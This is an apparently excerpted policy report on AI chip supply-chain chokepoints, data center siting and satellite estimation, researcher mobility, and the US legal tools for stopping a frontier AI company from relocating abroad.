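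South Korea's SK hynix earned 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Samsung's share had been 21 percent one quarter earlier. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). SK hynix had trouble synchronizing data signals in its newest generation, HBM4, which delayed customers' approval.

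The three companies' ranking can evidently change within months, but no fourth company has reached their level. If even the market leader can have trouble with a new generation, a company that now makes ordinary memory would probably need several years to catch up.

TSMC then joins the processor and memory by a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon whose wiring is far denser than ordinary packaging allows. TSMC essentially controls CoWoS, but it has closer substitutes than lithography does. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) mentions competition from Intel's method, EMIB. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Nvidia and large cloud companies are also turning to the packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC.

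New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). An experienced packaging company could therefore probably offer an alternative within one to three years.

Server assembly is the easiest step to move. Manufacturers mount the finished packages on boards and install them in racks with networking, power supplies and liquid cooling. Taiwan's Foxconn says it has around 40 percent of the AI server market, where it competes with Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro. These companies have plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere, and an electronics company could set up a new line in about a year.

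| Step | Who can do it | Where | Time for a new entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (about half of AI chips sold through 2025), Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Mostly the United States | A few years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (about three-quarters together) | Mostly the United States | Perhaps a decade |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (100%) | Netherlands, with key parts from Germany and the United States | ASML took 23 years |
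| Fabrication | TSMC (nearly all leading AI chips); Samsung and Intel as alternatives | Mostly Taiwan | More than 5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (50%), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Several years for a maker of ordinary memory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (nearly all CoWoS); Intel and Amkor as alternatives | Mostly Taiwan | 1 to 3 years for a packaging company |
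| Server assembly | Foxconn (about 40%), Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro and others | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere | About a year |

Only the lithography figure in the last column comes from a completed project, and the others are rough estimates. EUV machines have only one supplier. Fabrication and packaging come close, since TSMC's competitors could not take over its volume for years. Design software and memory each have three main suppliers.

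### How one scarce step limits the rest

Suppose suppliers can provide processor dies for 100 chips, packaging for 90 and memory for 60. They can finish 60 chips, and doubling the supply of dies would not add one more. If D, P and M are the numbers of chips that each input would allow, then:

Chips finished = the smallest of D, P and M

Oil supply is the total of what each country produces, so when one country stops pumping, the market loses at most that country's share. But chip production falls to zero if the only supplier of a necessary input stops and stocks run out. A government that controls one such input can therefore limit chip production without controlling the rest of the supply chain.

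How soon a supplier's refusal to sell takes effect depends on the step. Fabs that already have EUV machines can keep using them if ASML stops selling new ones, although they will eventually need its spare parts and service. A company that TSMC refused to supply would run out of new chips much sooner, because it would have only its stock and whatever was already in production. Fabrication takes about 12 weeks, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of eight weeks for memory and packaging.

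A buyer that SK hynix turns away can go to Samsung or Micron, so an embargo on memory would require all three suppliers to take part, with the backing of both the South Korean and American governments. But a disaster at SK hynix alone could remove up to half of the world's HBM supply, and rivals already running at full capacity could replace little of it at first.

### Why memory ran short before lithography

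The step with the fewest suppliers isn't always the one in shortest supply. ASML has had no competitor in EUV lithography, yet packaging and then memory limited the supply of AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The best evidence is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which estimates how much of each component went to the four largest American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

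In late 2024 and early 2025, the four used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share fell to between 80 and 85 percent after TSMC expanded. By then memory had become the limit, and in the second half of 2025 they used almost all the world's HBM. Yet over the two years they used only about 11 percent of the most advanced processor wafers. These figures are model estimates, and the quarterly ones are less certain than the annual ones, but the gap between 11 percent and nearly all is too large to be explained by error.

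The gap exists because phones, laptops and networking equipment also need advanced processors. When AI designers wanted more wafers, they could outbid the makers of those products instead of waiting for a new fab. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so AI designers had few other buyers to outbid, and making more chips required more factories and equipment.

Each new chip also needs more memory than the last. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components.

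The shortage grew in 2026. In the third quarter, SK hynix's revenue passed 100 trillion won ($75 billion) for the first time, more than four times its level a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80 percent (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). The company has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, which will make it harder for a newcomer to get a large order filled.

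The large memory makers moved toward advanced products, leaving a gap in the market for older memory. Taiwan's Nanya filled some of it and increased its revenue by about 60 percent in one quarter, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). This ordinary displacement happened because smaller companies already knew how to make older memory, but none of them could do the same for HBM.

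Packaging is also scarce again. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift*, found that TSMC was short of both packaging and its most advanced wafers in September. TSMC plans to double its CoWoS packaging capacity from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

Lithography may be the next limit. New fabs and memory plants need ASML's machines, and memory makers now provide about half of its revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Some customers have reportedly offered to buy EUV machines for SK hynix. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. ASML now expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to Evertiq's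 *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Its growth depends on how quickly its suppliers Zeiss and TRUMPF can expand.

A chip shortage alone does not prevent displacement and may speed it up. If American developers gave up frontier AI and suppliers were willing to sell to anyone, factories would keep making as many chips as before, and developers elsewhere who had been waiting for chips could buy them. The world's total compute would hardly change.

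### What an earthquake or a war over Taiwan would do

The concentration of chipmaking helps a few states control the supply of chips, but it also means that a single accident can affect everyone. When a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment running again within ten hours and lost about $90 million. Its fabs are evidently well prepared for earthquakes, though most of them were on the other side of the island from the epicenter.

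A war or blockade would be much worse. The 2026 war with Iran left most of the world's oil production running, whereas the loss of Taiwan would stop nearly all production of leading AI chips. For years, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad could replace only a small part of that production, and some chips made in Arizona still have to be packaged in Taiwan. The American companies that depend most on TSMC would suffer most. Huawei, which had about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, has a separate manufacturing chain that might survive.

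But chips, unlike oil, are not used up when they run. If the supply of new chips stopped, developers could keep training and running models on the chips they had, but their computing capacity would stop growing. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that new chips add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at the same rate and few chips are retired, a year without new ones would leave the world with about 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. That would be a severe setback, but nearly all of the remaining compute would belong to the companies and countries that already had it, and a newcomer would find it very hard to buy any.

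## Are data centers and researchers as hard to move as chip factories?

Data centers and researchers are both much easier to move than chip factories. A company with enough money and chips can build a very large data center in under two years, and a researcher can change countries in about the time it takes to get a visa. Data centers stay concentrated mainly because anyone who builds one elsewhere still has to get chips from the same few suppliers.

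### The largest sites

In late November 2026, the largest known AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI, its chips are together as powerful as 1.475 million Nvidia H100s, and its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was second, with chips as powerful as about 1.02 million H100s.

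A site like this costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which would make Colossus 2 a $47 billion project. Of the $38 billion per gigawatt, $26 billion pays for servers and networking, and the rest for land, buildings and power connections. So about two-thirds of the investment is in equipment that the owner could, at least physically, move elsewhere.

Data centers are faster to build than chip factories. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2, next to an existing building, in February 2025, and the first chips were running by October. By June 2026 the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceXAI powered it quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. The largest sites generally go from empty land to operation in under two years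 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*), while TSMC's factory in Arizona took more than four. The think tank CNAS (2026) considers chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

Developers also change their minds about where to build. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Microsoft then took a 900-megawatt site next door.

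New hosts find it hard to catch up because the leaders keep growing. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The record rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 1.1 million in mid-2026. The trend comes from only ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them at random to allow for errors, annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

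If a country took two years to copy today's largest data center, the largest one would by then be eleven times the size of the copy on the same trend. Growth may be less smooth than that, though. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with a return to the trend around the end of that year.

### What a satellite can see

Nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat, and most of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors. Epoch AI's analysts look for a building with rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. From the type of cooler and the number and size of its fans, they estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

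IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing hardware. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

To estimate a data center's compute from its power, the analysts divide by the power that each chip and its share of the server draw to get the number of chips, then multiply by the chip's speed. They need to know which chips are inside, which satellites can't show. Unless the owner has disclosed the chip type, they infer it from estimates of which company bought which chips, and when.

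The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, but errors can be larger. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious outside fans.

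Chinese sites are a harder test because less information about them is public, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in the country. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts.

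Three of the four buildings appear to be running. One satellite image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower, and in others the fans have colored "ghosts", which means the blades were turning. About 76 percent of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three buildings at 170 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye then matched the buildings' opening dates to Huawei's estimated chip sales four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

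Horinger had 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity at the time of the comparison, and about 5.5 percent by the end of November, after Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2. Horinger has nearly 14 percent as much power as Colossus 2, so its chips do less than half as much computing per watt. At least one other Chinese site is probably larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the equivalent of 123,000 H100 chips for a campus that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, may be using.

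The method is weakest at guessing which chips a site contains. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate fell by only 1 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI had changed its view of which chips were inside. A government that wanted to enforce a limit on compute would therefore need inspectors or sales records as well as satellites.

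Satellites are better at giving early warning. Land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was operating, though at Colossus 2 the gap was less than eight months. Spotting one giant site is also much easier than accounting for every chip. In early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, it has probably missed few that are bigger than those it lists. But roughly half of that compute is in places it has not identified, many of them smaller, and developers can spread training over several sites.

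### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

A chip in Malaysia may belong to an American company that rents it to a Chinese one, so a country's share of compute depends on whether one counts the chips located there, owned there or used there. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

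Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (owners of very large cloud data centers) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

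| What Epoch AI counts | Result | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China | Who owns and uses the chips; customs records can also miss undeclared shipments |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | 71% with five American hyperscalers, just over 5% with Chinese companies | Smuggled chips, computing rented abroad, chips from smaller designers |
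| Use at the end of 2025 | Probably less than half by the five best-supplied frontier developers | Frontier work at Microsoft and Amazon; some use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies |
| Individual sites in late 2026 | 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power | Roughly half of the world's AI compute, including many smaller sites |

China's share by location is about twice its share by ownership. Smuggled chips probably explain part of the gap, since the ownership data exclude them. The two counts also cover different periods. All these shares are based on the chips' rated speed, which may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's.

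Figures on who uses AI compute are the least certain and perhaps the most relevant to displacement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. A lab that rents couldn't take the chips with it if it left the United States. It would have to find a new provider, most likely one of the same five companies or a customer of the same chipmakers.

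But renting also makes it easier for one developer to replace another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. The computing capacity passed from one frontier developer to another without any chips leaving Memphis. If a careful company gave up frontier AI, its landlords would have a strong commercial reason to rent its capacity to a less careful one. A newcomer could also bid for some of the compute that the leading developers don't use, although other customers already rent or use much of it.

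### Money and energy in the Gulf

Malaysia makes no advanced AI processors, but it already hosts large data centers. One site near Johor Bahru had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, more than three times as many as Horinger has now. The Gulf states can offer more than Malaysia because they have cheap energy and some of the world's largest state investment funds. If a country were to compete to host frontier AI development that others restrict, it might well be a Gulf state.

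The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious project. In May 2025, OpenAI and partners including Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati company G42 announced a data center in Abu Dhabi, on a 10-square-mile campus that will eventually have 5 gigawatts of capacity under the plan, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts of IT power would cost about $190 billion.

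The Stargate UAE site was still under construction in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projected the first 200 megawatts for December and a full gigawatt for around January 2028. These dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's newest satellite image was a year old and a similar data center in nearby Ajman was more than a year late.

The chips are exported under American license. Reported agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Epoch AI expects the site's first 200 megawatts to hold the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s. That is 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, so this phase alone would use up a year's allowance. The full gigawatt would hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. Each chip in Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is worth nearly nine H100s by Epoch AI's figures, so the remainder would take about 200,000 Rubin chips,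 or two more years' allowance. If the reported limit holds and the site has no other source of chips, it can't fill up before 2028, even if construction finishes sooner.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, announced a 500-megawatt data center with Musk's xAI in November 2025. That month the US Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each GB300 is counted as one processor, the full 35,000 would provide almost 90,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Horinger. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of large sites included the Abu Dhabi campus but nothing in Saudi Arabia. This is weak evidence that Saudi Arabia lags, because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and may have missed a large site abroad.

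The Gulf states could pay for frontier data centers and power them, but the United States controls how fast they can fill them with chips. If Washington stopped issuing licenses, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running, but the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate a host that could buy no more chips would lose two-thirds of its share every year. The war with Iran has added another difficulty. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

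### Where researchers work and how often they move

Researchers are less concentrated than chips. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and estimated that they were roughly the top fifth of the field. Of this group, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. In the top 2 percent of the field, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China. Yet 47 percent of the larger group had earned their first degree in China, and only 18 percent in the United States. The data are now four years old and leave out people at frontier companies who no longer publish.

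The United States therefore depends on people who could, in principle, go home. Most have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. MacroPolo also found less migration overall, with 42 percent of the researchers in its top fifth working outside their home country in 2022, down from 55 percent in 2019.

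Researchers change employers much more often than they change countries. According to the investment firm SignalFire's 2025 figures, Anthropic kept 80 percent of its staff for at least two years, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. Meta built a new frontier laboratory in 2025 largely by hiring competitors' staff with enormous pay offers. A company with enough money can assemble a team in months to replace a frontier developer in the same country.

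China has less need to recruit abroad than it once did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of more than 200 researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American developers in early 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. So even if every expert in the United States stayed there, China would have enough people to build advanced models.

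Researchers are harder than chips for a company to move, but also harder for a government to keep in the country. If a frontier company moved from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi, its staff could refuse to go. Many would have families, homes and visas to consider, and competitors in California would quickly offer them jobs. But while a democratic government can block a shipment of chips at the border, it can't easily stop a researcher from resigning and emigrating, even where secrecy laws limit what that person may reveal.

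Researchers can move more easily than equipment, but their expertise is of limited use for frontier AI without chips. Mistral's founders, for example, took their expertise to Paris but still trained their models on Nvidia hardware.

### Former ASML engineers in China

EUV lithography is a good test of how far know-how can spread without machines. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen laboratory team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

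Recruiters sought out Chinese-born ASML engineers, some of them recently retired, and offered signing bonuses of about $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit received an identity card with a false name. Lin Nan had led work on light sources at ASML, and Lin's team at a Shanghai research institute filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Reuters also described about 100 recent graduates who took lithography parts apart to learn how to copy them, a group that a few veterans could guide.

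The account relies on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the project can say how much time the engineers saved it. The engineers must have known which approaches ASML had tried and abandoned. But they could not bring Zeiss's mirrors or ASML's other suppliers, and optics were reportedly among the prototype's main weaknesses.

Chip manufacturing offers an older example. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which soon narrowed TSMC's lead. A Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, by which time TSMC had already suffered much of the damage. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of China's SMIC, and about two years later SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometer chips. SMIC had the machines for that generation, and Liang knew how to make them work together.

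In both cases, one or a few experienced people made a disproportionate difference. Expertise is therefore a poor chokepoint, because the few people who have it can work for whoever pays them and can teach others. An export control on machines still delays a rival even when some of the engineers have left, because the rival has to build the machines itself.

### When AI does more of the research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. If they did nine-tenths of the work that once took 1,000 people, 100 people could do the rest. A company that wanted to relocate would then need to persuade fewer people to move, and a new company would need to hire fewer. This may help less in practice, because people would be left with the tasks AI does worst, which may require the scarcest experts.

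A country with few experts could rent AI help from abroad if a supplier was willing to sell it. It could also run a stolen model or an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. The country would then import much of the expertise as a file instead of recruiting people. The frontier companies would still have an advantage if they kept their best research models to themselves.

But AI agents that do research run on chips. A laboratory that replaced 900 people with agents would need computing capacity for both the agents and the experiments they designed, and a rival with ten times as many chips could run far more of both. As AI takes over research, know-how becomes easier to copy, but using it on a large scale depends more on compute.

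Chipmaking will probably change more slowly, because someone still has to polish the mirrors, run the wafers and wait to see how many chips work. AI can suggest better experiments, but each test of a manufacturing process takes weeks or months in a real factory.

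## Could a government stop an AI company from leaving?

The United States could use existing laws to stop a frontier AI company from taking its chips and money abroad. It would have more trouble keeping the company from moving its model weights, and it has almost no way to stop researchers from resigning and emigrating. The executive branch holds nearly all of these powers and can decide not to use them.

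### The argument that a company can't leave

In the February 2026 Redwood Research essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Anders Woodruff considers a company that wants to escape American control entirely, perhaps after a quarrel with the government or because of a strict safety law. Moving its head office would not be enough while it still rented servers from Amazon or Microsoft, because the US government could give orders to those providers. The company would therefore have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

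According to the same argument, American law gives the president power over most of this. Shipping chips abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the president can restrict it. The president can also freeze money and forbid transactions with foreigners. These orders don't need approval from Congress, and anyone who defies them can go to prison.

The company could not leave in secret either. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would have to move millions. One million of Nvidia's recent chips, at 72 to a rack, fill about 14,000 racks that weigh some 19,000 tonnes. Hundreds of employees would know about the plan, and so would the cloud companies, banks and shippers whose help the company needed. They would be breaking the law too.

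The remaining option is to leave without the American assets, but Woodruff expects a company that did so would lose its lead unless it was already far ahead. Most of the chips it uses are in the United States. Washington could press chipmakers not to sell it more, and any bank that wanted to do business in America would avoid it. Its employees would probably not remember enough to keep up with the competitors they had left behind.

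The essay's argument is strong on chips and money. It is weaker on model weights, because Woodruff assumes that moving them would be illegal, but no general export rule has covered them since November 2026. Woodruff concedes that individual staff members could probably leave with their own savings.

### American export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

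US export controls cover much more than sales to foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so a company that sends its own servers to its own building abroad is exporting them. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts, and frontier laboratories employ many foreign citizens.

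Not every item subject to the regulations needs a license. Whether an AI chip needs one depends mainly on its destination and on where the recipient is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from November, requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to that list. The rule also restored older license requirements for groups of countries that include China and the Gulf states.

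Commerce can act quickly. It published the November rule on the 16th, put it into effect on the 19th, and only then began taking comments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A letter to a single company is even faster. In August 2022, one such letter required Nvidia, effective immediately, to get a license to sell its best AI chips to China.

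TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so the United States also needs legal authority over goods that never enter its territory. The foreign direct product rule provides that authority. It covers a foreign-made AI chip if the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software. It also covers the chip if the factory, or any equipment essential to production there, including testing equipment, is itself the product of such technology. Every advanced chip factory outside China depends on some American machines or software, so the rule covers practically every chip a frontier company would want, wherever the chip is going.

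The Huawei case shows how well this can work. In May 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips that Huawei designed and TSMC made. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments that September. No Taiwanese law required it to, but TSMC had more to lose from losing access to American equipment than from losing one of its largest customers.

The law on model weights is less settled. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the entry for weights.

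The Commerce Department can still act against particular models. In June 2026, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access to both late on a Friday, according to Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt. Someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government. Wheatley (2026) describes the ban as abrupt in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. By the end of the month, the administration was also restricting OpenAI and facing growing criticism (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*).

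So the government doesn't need a standing rule on weights if it learns of a transfer in time. Amazon's role in the affair also supports Woodruff's point about secrecy, since a laboratory's investors and landlords may report a transfer.

### Emergency powers, foreign buyers and allied licenses

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the basis of most American financial sanctions. To use it, a president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A frontier company would find it hard to avoid such dealings, because it would need foreign landlords, banks or investors to move.

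If the company is American, the threat less obviously comes from abroad. Woodruff replies that governments have read the clause broadly and that frontier AI beyond American control would probably qualify. That seems right, because presidents have declared such emergencies readily. But IEEPA lets a president freeze property, and take ownership of it only during armed conflict. It also exempts ordinary travel and "informational materials" such as books and films.

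If the company tried to leave by selling itself to a foreign buyer, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review the sale, and the president could forbid it. China used a similar power to block Meta's purchase of Manus.

Allied governments have their own licensing laws. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, Japan began controlling exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, including immersion lithography machines, to all destinations in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024. Ministers in both countries can add to their control lists without a new statute. But a relocating laboratory would buy finished chips, so Dutch and Japanese licenses would matter only if the host country tried to build its own chip factories, which would take far longer than the laboratory could wait.

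Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act lets the government require permits for strategic goods. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers that exporters need a permit to supply. That September it announced that most chip exports to South Africa would need permits, in a dispute over Taiwan's office there, but it suspended the plan within days. Taiwan evidently has the legal power to refuse chips to a whole country, but it has seldom tried.

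| Measure | Legal basis | Does it need new legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Require licenses for chips going to a country or company | Export Control Reform Act | No |
| Extend this to chips made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No |
| Forbid the transfer of a particular model | Export Control Reform Act | No, but courts have barely tested it |
| Freeze money and forbid foreign transactions | IEEPA | No, but the president must declare an emergency |
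| Block a sale to a foreign buyer | Foreign investment review | No |
| Refuse chips or chipmaking machines from abroad | Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese export laws | No |
| Forbid Americans to do AI research for a foreign company | Existing law covers only weapons, military intelligence and similar work | Probably |
| Take over the company | No general power | Yes |

The last row is why Woodruff considers it much easier to keep a company in the country than to nationalize it.

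### A laboratory announces a move to Singapore

Suppose Congress passes a strict licensing law for frontier training, and an American laboratory that rents nearly all its compute announces that it will move to Singapore. (Singapore is only an example, and its government might well not want the company.)

If an AI company tried to leave, the chips it uses in American data centers would stay there at first, because they belong to companies that rent them out. Those companies have other customers and don't want to defy the government. The AI company could still receive new chips in Singapore until it moved its headquarters, because shipments there need no license if the recipient is American and the exporter reports them. The Commerce Department could close that gap by sending letters to the few suppliers the company relies on.

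The president could sign an order under IEEPA the same day to freeze the laboratory's foreign dealings. American banks would comply at once, and the laboratory might soon be unable to pay its staff or its suppliers in Singapore.

The government could also forbid the transfer of the weights, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the ban might come too late. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can send in under 15 minutes. If the laboratory copied its models to Singapore the week before its announcement, it may not have broken any export rule. Companies already run released models in data centers around the world, so many weights are abroad, though mostly on machines that American cloud companies own.

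Within a year, the government could do much more to restrict the supply of new chips, as it took only four months to cut off Huawei. Once the laboratory had its headquarters in Singapore, it would lose the exemption for American companies and need a license for every shipment. The Commerce Department could put it on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need special permission to buy American technology, and the foreign direct product rule would extend that requirement to chips from TSMC. If the laboratory designed its own chip, TSMC would have to presume that the chip was controlled, and the November rule leaves designers in countries that need licenses fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

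The laboratory could still run whatever chips it had abroad, but its share of the world's compute would shrink quickly, as a Gulf host's share would without new licenses. It could rent computing from an American cloud company in Singapore, since the new limits on remote access cover only customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, but it would then depend again on a company subject to US government orders.

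The government couldn't stop every part of the move. Researchers can emigrate, and even IEEPA exempts their travel. The government also can't recall weights that have left the country, or switch off chips that a foreign company owns abroad. And if the laboratory posted its weights publicly online, the export regulations wouldn't apply to them, because they exempt published software. The laboratory would lose exclusive control of the model, but someone who cared more about spreading it than about profit might accept that.

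At the end of the year, the laboratory would have many of its people, last year's models and a shrinking share of the world's compute. It could still sell a useful product, but it probably couldn't stay at the frontier.

### Moving a little at a time

Announcing a departure gives the government a reason to act, so a shrewder company would leave its existing chips where they are and put its new ones abroad without announcing it.

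Because compute grows so fast, a company could soon have most of its compute abroad by placing only new capacity there. If its compute triples every year and all the additions go abroad, the share still in the United States after t years is 1/3ᵗ. Half would be abroad after about eight months, two-thirds after one year and 89 percent after two. If only half of each year's additions went abroad, the foreign share would reach a third after one year and 44 percent after two.

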